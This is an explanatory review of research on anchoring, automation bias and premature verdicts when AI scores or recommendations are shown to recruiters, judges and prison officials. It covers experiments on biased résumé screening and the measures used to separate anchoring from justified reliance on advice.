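# Anchoring and premature verdicts when AI helps screen applicants and defendants

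## What anchoring and a premature verdict are, and how they are measured

Anchoring occurs when a value or verdict seen early influences a later judgement more than its information justifies. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by showing people a number and then asking them for an estimate. People shown a higher number tend to give a higher estimate. The effect matters in practice because employers and courts now use software to help them judge people. A recruiter who opens an application, or a judge who opens a case, may see the software's assessment of the person before any of the evidence. Researchers disagree about whether seeing that assessment first distorts the reviewer's later decision or merely informs it. It is also unclear whether reviewers do better when they have to weigh the evidence before ranking people or making a decision.

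### What the reviewer sees

Hiring software can show a recruiter a list of applicants with a score beside each name, often a match percentage for how closely the CV fits the job description. If the list is sorted from highest to lowest score, each applicant's position repeats that assessment. Some products add a recommendation, such as "invite" or "reject". The recruiter may have to click again to see the CV, application letter and any test results.

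A court risk report gives one defendant a score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence. The score is a number or a category, such as low, medium or high. Some reports also recommend a decision, such as release or detention. Besides the report, the judge has the charge, the criminal record and the lawyers' arguments.

A score describes a person and leaves the reviewer to work out what to do, whereas a recommendation proposes an action. In the AI-first order, the reviewer sees the score or recommendation before stating any judgement. In the judgement-first order, the reviewer reads the file and states a judgement, then sees the tool's output and may revise that judgement.

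*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that public bodies mostly work AI-first. The system displays its assessment and the official gets a few options, typically one button to validate it and another to modify it. The official never states a judgement of their own, which matters a great deal for measurement.

### One applicant, three ways to go wrong

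Suppose a woman applies for a job as payroll manager with a CV, a professional certificate from abroad, a reference and a work sample. The software does not recognise the certificate, so it displays a match of 45% and recommends rejection.

Suppose a recruiter who never saw the tool's score of 45% would rate an applicant 70 out of 100. The tool does better than chance, so a sensible recruiter might lower the rating to 64 on learning the score. If a recruiter sees the score first and settles on 55, the extra nine-point drop, which the information doesn't warrant, is anchoring.

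Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output or failing to look for evidence against it. The recruiter shows it by rejecting the applicant on the tool's recommendation without opening the certificate that would have exposed the mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes such commission errors, where a person adopts wrong output, from omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A recruiter would make an omission error by missing a warning in the applicant's reference because the tool had recommended her without flagging it.

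A premature verdict is an overall judgement of a person formed before the reviewer has weighed the available evidence. For example, a recruiter might decide from the first page of a CV that an applicant is unsuitable, before looking at her work sample. A gap in employment or a spelling mistake can be enough to prompt such a verdict, without any AI involved. The verdict may be correct, but forming it early is risky because people who already lean towards one option tend to interpret later evidence in its favour.

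Anchoring, automation bias and a premature verdict often occur together, as when a recruiter sees a score of 45%, makes up their mind and skims the rest of the application. They can also occur separately. Automation bias requires that the machine be wrong, while a perfectly accurate score can still anchor someone who gives it too much weight. A verdict is premature if it is reached too early, whatever prompted it. Researchers do not separate the terms this clearly. Rosbach and colleagues use one measure of reliance on the machine as a proxy for both automation bias and anchoring, and they note that some researchers treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias.

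### The wheel of fortune

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among participants who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

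To compare such results across questions, researchers use an anchoring index. It divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean the wheel made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean estimates moved one for one with the wheel's number. Here the gap between the estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors.

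Because the index compares only a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group, it can't show which group's estimates moved, or whether both did. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) addressed this by adding a calibration group that gave estimates without an anchor. They set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, and could then express each anchored estimate as a position among the unanchored ones. Nearly every serious test of AI advice also includes a group that never sees the number.

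### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether trained people anchor on things they care about, using legal professionals in Germany and invented cases. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes one experiment in which judges considered a sentencing demand from a prosecutor who was in fact a computer science student. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. The anchoring index was just under 0.36, very close to the index from the wheel experiment on African countries in the UN.

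Participants might still take a student's demand for a considered opinion. The experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) ruled that out, and Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes them more fully. The case concerned a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one experiment, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. They read the case and the relevant passages of the penal code, then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said clearly that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Each participant marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, then passed sentence in the role of the judge. Sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation and were higher after the nine-month demand.

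Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment junior lawyers with some courtroom practice threw the dice themselves and wrote the resulting demand on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the task for an AI model, reports that the lawyers' average sentence was 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine. Dividing the difference of 2.53 months by the anchor gap of six gives an index of about 0.42. When asked afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said the dice were irrelevant to their sentence.

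Experience did not reduce anchoring in these studies. In a related study by the same group, specialists in criminal law followed the prosecutor's demand about as much as colleagues without that background, and they felt surer of their sentences. Judges' confidence was unrelated to how much the demand had influenced them. This is a concern for any employer or court that relies on experienced staff to notice when a score is influencing them.

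*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. But it finds reduced or even null effects when the anchor is a random number, as in the wheel and dice studies, so those striking results should be read with caution. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, with some signs of publication bias. The second figure ought to be larger, because a study without a control group can only compare a high anchor with a low one, and so measures their opposite effects together.

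An anchor can change someone's numerical estimate without changing their decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found large anchoring effects on doctors' judgements of risk, but the doctors chose the same treatments whether the anchor was high or low. Making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce the effect on their judgements.

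Whether screening decisions would hold up equally well depends partly on how an anchor affects thinking, and theories disagree about that. Englich favours the selective accessibility model, in which someone who considers whether a nine-month sentence is right looks for reasons why it might be, and those reasons then come to mind first. To test this, she and her colleagues had legal professionals throw dice to set a sentencing demand, then sort words as incriminating or exculpatory as quickly as they could. Participants sorted the incriminating words faster after a high demand. If the model is right, a low match percentage makes an applicant's weaknesses easier to think of, which brings the screener close to a premature verdict.

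According to the rival theory, scale distortion, an anchor does not change people's beliefs, only how they translate a belief into a number on a scale. The recruiter might then write 55 instead of 70 and think no worse of the applicant. Bystranowski and colleagues judge that the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some cases. Under either theory, an employer who invites only applicants scoring above 60 would not invite this one.

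### Weight of advice

A score from a working tool differs from a dice throw in one important way: it contains information, and a reviewer ought to take some notice of it. Researchers who study advice therefore measure how far people move towards it. The standard measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the reviewer moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

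If a recruiter first rates an applicant 40, sees an AI score of 80 and then changes the rating to 60, the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the recruiter ignored the score, and 1 means that the recruiter adopted it. The value is below 0 when the recruiter moves away from the score and above 1 when the recruiter overshoots it. The measure is undefined when the first rating equals the score, because the formula then divides by zero.

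Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but that people move only about 30% of the way on average. They also give a mean weight of 0.54 for general practitioners who got AI advice on patients' cancer risk. So people who have already committed themselves to an estimate often give advice too little weight, whereas critics of AI-first screening worry that people give it too much. The measure alone cannot show that anyone was biased, because moving halfway may be too little if the tool is excellent and is certainly too much if it is useless.

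Nobody can compute the weight of advice when the reviewer sees the AI's score first, because the formula needs an estimate she made before seeing it. If a recruiter sees an 80 and then writes 60, her weight of advice depends on what she would have written on her own. It would be 0.5 if she would have written 40, 0 if she would have written 60, and about 0.67 if she would have written 20. Her screen shows an 80 and a 60 in all three cases. Asking her afterwards what she would have written doesn't solve the problem, because she has already seen the AI's score.

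### Why agreement does not prove anchoring

Without a first estimate for comparison, reviewers' frequent agreement with the tool does not prove that they are rubber-stamping. Suppose, for example, that each file has two equally likely answers, the reviewer alone is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
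| **Reviewer wrong** | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

With only two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If neither influences the other, they agree on 54% of files and disagree on 46%. The AI is right in about 61% of those disagreements (0.28 / 0.46). A reviewer who knows these figures, and has no special reason to trust their own reading of a particular file, will be right most often by switching to the AI's answer whenever they disagree. Agreement then rises to 100% and accuracy from 60% to 70%. To an outside observer, the reviewer would seem to be approving the AI's answers automatically, even though they give the advice no more weight than it deserves.

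The conclusion holds only if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. If the AI's accuracy is 55%, it is right in only 0.22 / 0.49, or about 45%, of the disagreements, so a reviewer who always deferred to it would do worse than one who never looked at its output. Average accuracy may also be misleading for a particular file. The recruiter who has the foreign certificate knows something about the case that the tool missed, so the 61% no longer applies to it.

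Agreement rates from real use are hard to interpret. One example is RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's prison service uses to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite Saura and Aragó (2021) for the finding that officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. They also report that the tool's positive predictive value is 18%, which means that only 18% of the inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Officials do not see that figure when they use the system and probably do not know it.

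The two numbers alone do not establish excessive compliance, though Agudo and colleagues take them as a sign of it and may be right. The 18% concerns only inmates in the high-risk class, while the 3.2% covers all assessments. If most inmates fall into a low class, an official and a tool would nearly always agree even if they judged independently. For example, if each hypothetically put 98% of inmates in the low class, independently of the other, they would match on about 96% of inmates. An official and a tool that draw on the same criminal record will also often agree for the same reasons. And a click on "validate" looks the same whether the official studied the file and agreed, deferred to the tool, or just wanted to finish.

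The officials apparently lack the accuracy figures that would make following the tool a reasoned choice, and that does count against them. The reviewer in the worked example was entitled to give way because she knew the 60% and the 70%. It is hard to see how someone who knows neither could judge how much weight a "high risk" label deserves. Still, finding out whether the label anchors the officials would require knowing what they would have decided without it.

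### Comparisons that can identify anchoring

The most direct approach is to give all reviewers the same files but show the score only to a randomly chosen group. The gap between the two groups' judgements is the score's total influence. This method applies Jacowitz and Kahneman's calibration group to people's files. It measures influence on a group, as weight of advice does for an individual, but doesn't require anyone's first estimate. However, it cannot separate the justified part of the influence from the excess. In the payroll example, the gap would be 15 points, from 70 down to 55, but the comparison would not show that six of those points were reasonable.

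Researchers can measure the excess by controlling whether the advice is right. They take files for which they know the correct answer and attach a right recommendation to some and a wrong one to others. Even a careful reviewer will follow some wrong recommendations, since nobody can tell in advance which ones are wrong, so researchers check whether reviewers follow the right ones more often. If reviewers follow both equally often, their own reading of the file adds nothing.

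When researchers also have each person's unaided answer, they can count the correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The rate of such reversals was about 7%. Some of them might have happened without the AI, because people seldom repeat their own estimates exactly.

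The test closest to the definition of anchoring varies when the advice appears. Everyone gets the same file and the same score, but one group sees the score before judging and the other after. Both groups have identical information when they make their final decision, so a difference between them cannot come from the information in the score. Agudo and colleagues used this comparison in mock criminal cases modelled on RisCanvi's sequence. Englich reports a similar effect of order in court. When the prosecutor spoke first, a demand for nine months led to longer sentences than a demand for three, but this difference disappeared when the defence spoke first and asked for one month.

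In that courtroom result, the defence's one month may have become the new anchor, and Englich concedes that judges would probably lean towards the defence if it always went first. A reviewer's own first judgement can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Nobody gave the students an anchor, but they apparently worked out the first few steps and stayed too close to that result. A recruiter who writes down 40 before seeing the score may likewise stay too close to 40. A difference between judgements made with early and late advice therefore shows that order matters, but researchers need files with known answers to find out which order makes reviewers more accurate.

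## Résumé screeners who were given racially biased recommendations

Employers who use screening software often leave the final choice to a person, and some laws rely on that person to catch the software's errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people catch them when the software favours applicants of one race. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, and describe the study as the largest so far of people making decisions with racially biased AI. Most participants went along with the bias, but the kind of choice the researchers gave them makes it harder to tell whether this was anchoring.

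### The screening task

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. The jobs came from 16 occupations. Eight were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, with average salaries of $110,000 to $135,000. The other eight were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher, and paid $30,000 to $35,000.

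Four of the five applicants were qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All the applicants were male, and the researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. The fifth applicant had a résumé for a different occupation and served as an attention check. The researchers discarded the decisions in which participants chose him, 345 of the original 2,300. They discarded another 429 because early participants had seen the wrong proportions of recommendations.

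To make the qualified applicants equally good, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The match is approximate. Each history got fewer than five ratings on average, and the four histories for home health aides still differed strongly by the researchers' measure.

Participants saw a green tick if an AI supposedly recommended interviewing the applicant and a red cross if it did not. The researchers had set these marks in advance, and no AI ran during the experiment. Each participant worked through four scenarios. The first had no recommendations. The other three, in random order, had neutral recommendations (a tick for one White and one non-White applicant), moderately biased ones and severely biased ones.

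Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who passed over the unqualified applicant ended up with two from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues recorded which group had the majority. Their finding that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time therefore refers to how often that group had the majority, not to each applicant's chance of an interview. If 90% of decisions have a White majority, each qualified White applicant has about a 95% chance of an interview and each qualified non-White applicant about 55%. With no racial preference, each would have a 75% chance, so the non-White applicants still suffer a serious loss despite being just as qualified.

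### How the researchers set the bias

For severe bias, the researchers gave ticks to both qualified applicants from one group and crosses to both from the other. To set a realistic level for moderate bias, they measured how three existing language models ranked résumés. These models turn a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A program can then rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job description's.

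The researchers combined the work histories from the experiment with different names and associations to make 16,384 résumés. They ranked these against several versions of each job description and looked at who made the top 10%. The same work histories appeared under every name, so any racial difference had to come from the names and associations. In tests covering each model and occupation, White applicants made the top 10% significantly more often than Black applicants in 92% of tests, than Asian applicants in 90%, and than Hispanic applicants in 73%.

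The researchers averaged over models and occupations to set how often the simulated AI would favour White applicants, which ranged from 61% to 83.5% depending on the racial comparison and the status of the job. They also made a mirror-image version that favoured non-White applicants at the same rates. These rates may not be realistic, because all three models are variants of a single base model and the researchers had no access to commercial hiring products.

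The language models preferred White names even for low-status jobs. Wilson and colleagues call this preference "congruent" with stereotypes for both high- and low-status jobs, but their severe "congruent" bias favours non-White applicants for low-status jobs. The results are therefore easier to follow in terms of whom the AI favoured.

### How closely people followed the recommendations

The table gives the percentage of the AI's recommendations that favoured White applicants and the estimated percentage of participants' decisions that favoured them. The AI's moderate rates are averages over the three racial comparisons.

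| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias for non-White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
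| Severe bias for non-White applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose White and non-White majorities about equally often. The 41.4% for low-status jobs did not differ significantly from the neutral result, although it looks less even. Under moderate bias, people's choices closely matched the AI's rates, and the researchers found no significant difference between them in either kind of job. The evidence that moderate bias changed decisions is a little weaker than that match suggests, because three of the eight comparisons with the unaided or neutral results were not significant.

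Severe bias had a larger effect, but people still chose a majority from the group the AI did not favour in roughly 10% to 15% of decisions. Some may have noticed the bias and resisted it. However, when the AI always favours one group, any departure from its recommendations, even a careless one, makes people look less biased than the AI.

The severe bias was not very obvious to individual participants, so the results don't show that people fail to resist even blatant discrimination. There are six ways to give ticks to two of four applicants, and in two of them both ticks go to the same racial group. A tool that picked at random would therefore produce the "severe" pattern in a third of scenarios, and each participant saw that pattern only once. Moderate bias was even harder to spot because it existed as an average over many participants' screens. A recruiter who works through hundreds of applications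 with the same tool has a much better chance of noticing a pattern, but this experiment can't show whether that would help.

### Opinions of the AI, and the implicit association test

After the task, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. About half rated the quality as good. Those who rated the recommendations as good or important tended to follow them more, but a low opinion of them did little to reduce their influence. When the AI severely favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority than people were without AI.

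Participants who said the recommendations were not important resisted them only in some conditions. Their decisions changed by 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype of White people in high-status jobs and non-White people in low-status ones, but by 49.3% when it went against that stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar kind of discrimination more easily than its reverse. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices, so some may well have called the recommendations unimportant because they had just rejected them.

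Experience of hiring did not help predict people's choices, and neither did knowledge of AI in hiring or stated beliefs about race and status.

The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, which many employers use in bias training. Participants sorted words and pictures into categories as quickly as they could, and the researchers inferred from their speed how strongly they associated race with status. Half took the test before screening résumés and half afterwards. Those who screened first favoured White applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. Preference for Black applicants for high-status jobs rose by 13%, and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. In the Asian comparison, the main change was a 12.6% fall in preference for Asian applicants for low-status jobs.

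Wilson and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the follow-up comparisons between conditions was significant. More importantly, the effect of taking the test first did not differ significantly between the kinds of recommendation (p = 0.058). If the test had any effect, it may have reduced stereotyping with or without AI. People's test scores also did not predict their decisions.

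### Influence without proof of anchoring

The experiment does show that the recommendations influenced people. The AI's favoured group was random, and for high-status jobs the share of decisions with a White majority went from 9.3% to 90.4% when severe bias switched direction. Calculated the same way as the anchoring index for the wheel of fortune, the shift is 0.81 for a full reversal of the advice, compared with 0.36 for the wheel.

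However, the two figures measure different things. People who estimate the number of African countries in the UN can move their answer a little or a lot. A screener choosing between equally qualified applicants can only pick one or the other, so even a slight influence can decide the choice. Suppose a recruiter rates two applicants 70 each and adds one point for a green tick. She will pick the applicant with the tick every time, so she will agree with the AI 100% of the time. Yet she would still prefer an applicant rated 72 with a red cross to one rated 70 with a tick. A recruiter who added 20 points for the tick would make the same choices in this experiment, but she would make far worse mistakes in a real pool, where applicants are not equally qualified.

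Matching the applicants was a sensible way to detect racial bias, since it removed any legitimate reason to prefer one group. It also meant that following the AI didn't lower the quality of the applicants chosen. Participants knew nothing about the tool's accuracy, and the instructions described it as developed to help with hiring decisions. Someone who thinks a tool is slightly better than chance, and sees no other difference between two applicants, has good reason to use its recommendation as a tie-breaker. A reasonable person could therefore have produced these results without giving the AI more weight than it seemed to deserve.

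That defence does not help the rejected applicants. An employer whose staff break ties with a biased tool will discriminate by race even if none of them gives the tool too much weight. This discrimination may matter more to a regulator than whether the psychological mechanism is anchoring.

The experiment also lacked a group that judged applicants before seeing the AI's recommendations, which the researchers would have needed to isolate anchoring. Participants always completed the scenario without AI first, but it served as a baseline, and they never reassessed those applicants with recommendations. So the experiment can't show whether the recommendations changed how people read the résumés or only settled their final choice.

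The setting probably encouraged people to rely on the AI. The researchers recruited participants online and paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Participants didn't have to work with the people they chose, and they had only four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified résumé. The researchers set that limit to match the rush of real screening, which is often as quick. They acknowledge that studies of experienced recruiters and tests with scores instead of ticks and crosses are still needed.

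### When following the AI can be a mistake

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, used a task with right answers. They collected real professional biographies from the web and removed the sentence that gave the person's occupation. Online workers saw eight biographies at a time and had to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four were in an occupation easily confused with it, such as physician. Men and women were equally represented.

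Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of three tools: a neural network, a simpler "bag-of-words" model that relies on which words appear in a biography, or a program that picked at random. The screen looked the same for all three tools.

People working alone found 52% to 61% of the right biographies, depending on the occupation. The neural network found 79% to 89%, but people who saw its recommendations found 61% to 70%. People who saw recommendations from the bag-of-words model, which was about as accurate as the network, found 66% to 75%. These participants would have done better by always following either model. This fits the earlier finding that people often give advice too little weight.

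People also agreed with the bag-of-words model 70% to 81% of the time when it was wrong about a biography, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler model's choices easier to understand. This is a guess, since the screen gave no explanations and the choices of people working alone matched both models' about equally often.

The random recommendations are the most useful for thinking about anchoring because, like the loaded dice, they contained no information and still changed people's answers. For professors, people working alone were wrong about 41% of the biographies, so people who saw a wrong random recommendation should have agreed with it roughly 41% of the time if it had no effect on them. They agreed 60.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was still about the same as that of people working alone, because the random tool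 was right about as often as it was wrong and its correct recommendations offset the errors it caused. Unlike the lawyers who threw the dice, these participants believed they were getting advice from a trained system.

The results on gender are harder to interpret. Working alone, people correctly recognised female paralegals and teachers more often than male ones, by 9 and 10 percentage points. With the neural network's recommendations, those gaps fell to 3 and 2 points and were no longer significant. With the bag-of-words model, the paralegal gap grew to 15 points, and a 16-point gap favouring men appeared for surgeons. Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias while the bag-of-words model added to it.

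They describe the neural network as unbiased, but in their own figures it had significant gender gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. The random tool had no significant gender gaps, but people who saw its recommendations also favoured men as surgeons, by 13 points. So copying the bag-of-words model can't explain all of the bias in the surgeon task.

### Why some people seem to correct the AI

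In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a German study, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) found that people partly corrected a biased tool. They asked 260 German speakers to review applicants for two jobs, AI manager and software developer. Each job had eight applicants, shown with a photo, name, age, short list of degrees and past positions, and a score from 0 to 100% that participants could change with a slider. For half the participants, the tool scored Turkish applicants 10% lower than equally qualified German applicants. For the rest, it gave equally qualified applicants nearly the same score.

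People who saw the biased scores made more changes, and overall their changes reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The effect was small, accounting for about 1.6% of the variation in how much people moved the sliders. For the two German and two Turkish applicants who formed matched pairs, people narrowed the gap between the average scores by about 6 points when the tool was biased and by less than 2 points when it was not.

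Most people who had seen biased scores did not report noticing the bias. When asked directly, 41% of them said the tool favoured Germans, compared with 12% of those who had seen unbiased scores. People who moved the sliders more were no more likely to report bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that these people may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without recognising a pattern.

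Much of the apparent conflict with the American results comes from how the researchers measured people's responses. Suppose a tool gives a German applicant 80 and an equally qualified Turkish applicant 72, and a screener changes the scores to 78 and 75. With sliders, this counts as a correction, because the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 3. But if the screener has only one interview slot and gives it to the applicant with the higher score, she still invites the German applicant, which would count as following the AI in the American experiment. A screener can therefore correct most of a tool's bias and still choose the applicant it favored.

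The German task also made unfairness easier to see. When two applicants with nearly identical histories get different scores, the discrepancy is obvious even to someone who isn't thinking about ethnicity. A red cross on a good applicant is less suspicious if the screener assumes that the tool can recommend only some of the qualified people. The German experiment had no group that rated applicants without scores, so it can't show how much the sliders' starting positions influenced everyone, including those who saw fair scores. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that the scores may have worked as anchors, which could explain why people made fewer changes for the software developer job, where they were probably less sure what a good applicant looked like.

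## Recruiters and applicant rankings

The American résumé screeners saw the AI's recommendations before they chose, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. An employer who buys a ranking tool can choose whether recruiters see the ranking before or after they read the files, and whether to pay for a better or worse tool. Experiments on hiring have tested both choices, and neither had the effect on decisions that critics of AI-first screening would predict.

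### A ranking before or after the files

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, compared the two orders directly. They asked 122 people in Germany, most of them students, to play a hiring manager looking for sales managers. In each of five tasks, participants chose one of six applicants, who introduced themselves in audio recordings of about a minute. The ranking put two applicants in class A (high fit), two in class B and two in class C.

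Thirty-six participants worked AI-first, 44 worked judgement-first, and 42 never saw a ranking. The researchers had written the applicants' scripts to fit the job well, moderately or badly, so the ranking was always right. Participants did not know this and believed that an automated system had analysed the recordings.

The table gives the percentage of each group whose final choice was a class A applicant.

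| Task | No ranking | AI-first | Judgement-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| 2 | 76% | 72% | 73% |
| 3 | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Langer and colleagues expected people with a ranking to choose better than people without one. Over the first three tasks, people with a ranking did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers left the last two tasks out of that analysis because by task 4 almost everyone chose well without help.

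Comparing the two groups given a ranking tests for anchoring. If seeing the ranking early had anchored people, the AI-first group should have picked class A applicants more often than the judgement-first group. Over the first three tasks, the AI-first group picked them 83% of the time and the judgement-first group 84%. This shows no sign of anchoring, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the groups were small and the ranking agreed with what people could hear for themselves. Someone who copied the ranking would usually choose the same applicant as someone who listened carefully, and the researchers would have needed to include some wrong rankings to tell them apart.

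The early ranking did not save a significant amount of time either. The AI-first group took a little longer than the group without a ranking in the first task (442 seconds against 423) and a little less in the last (260 against 277). Playing all six recordings takes about six minutes, yet every group averaged less than five in tasks 4 and 5, so people in every group must have skipped recordings or cut them short. Even those without a ranking may have decided before hearing all the evidence.

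The order did change how people felt. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the decision averaged about 6.0 in the judgement-first group, 5.8 in the AI-first group and 5.7 without a ranking. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task well, also rose more in the judgement-first group. For these particular tasks, it rose from 5.30 to 5.74, compared with a rise from 5.23 to 5.50 in the AI-first group and no change from 5.21 without a ranking. The researchers had also expected the AI-first group to enjoy the work less, find it more monotonous and feel less responsible for their decisions, but found no significant differences.

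Langer and colleagues preregistered their predictions, but their footnotes disclose several changes. They originally predicted better choices only in the AI-first group, and later extended this to both groups with a ranking. They dropped a prediction that the judgement-first group would be faster than people without a ranking, and corrected the sample size they needed from 111 to 117. The most important change concerns satisfaction. They originally predicted that the AI-first group would be less satisfied, but replaced this with a prediction that the judgement-first group would be more satisfied, which the data supported. The AI-first group was about as satisfied as people without a ranking, so the satisfaction result deserves more caution than the self-efficacy result, for which they report no such change.

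The researchers suggest that people in the judgement-first group treated the ranking as feedback. It confirmed their first choice 84% of the time, which would probably make them feel competent. The ranking was right in this case, so the reassurance was deserved. But a tool that makes the same mistakes as the recruiter would be just as reassuring. If a recruiter and the software both miss the payroll manager's foreign certificate, the recruiter rejects her, sees that the software scored her as a 45% match, and feels surer of the decision.

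### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters tools that made mistakes. He hired 181 professionals through a freelancing platform at their own hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew the right answer for each one.

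Recruiters saw one application at a time and clicked buttons to reveal parts of it. One group had no AI. The other groups had a tool that was always right, right about 85% of the time ("good AI") or right about 75% of the time ("bad AI"), and the instructions gave its approximate accuracy. Everyone practiced on four applications without AI and eight more under their assigned condition, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

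The table adds Dell’Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| Tool | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

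Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools were less accurate, but this depends on the measure of accuracy. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision, and a confidence-weighted measure gives the most points for being confidently right and the fewest for being confidently wrong. On that measure, the group with the weaker, 75% tool did better (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls). The groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The share of correct decisions seems more important for hiring, because an applicant either gets the interview or doesn't, however sure the recruiter was.

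The evidence on attention is stronger, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, a clear difference. Those with the 85% tool spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The worse tool seems to have made recruiters more careful, but the better one did not make them less careful than they would have been without AI. The number of clicks, the other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

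Popular retellings have overstated the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The estimates show slightly better decisions with high-quality AI, though that difference is not significant either.

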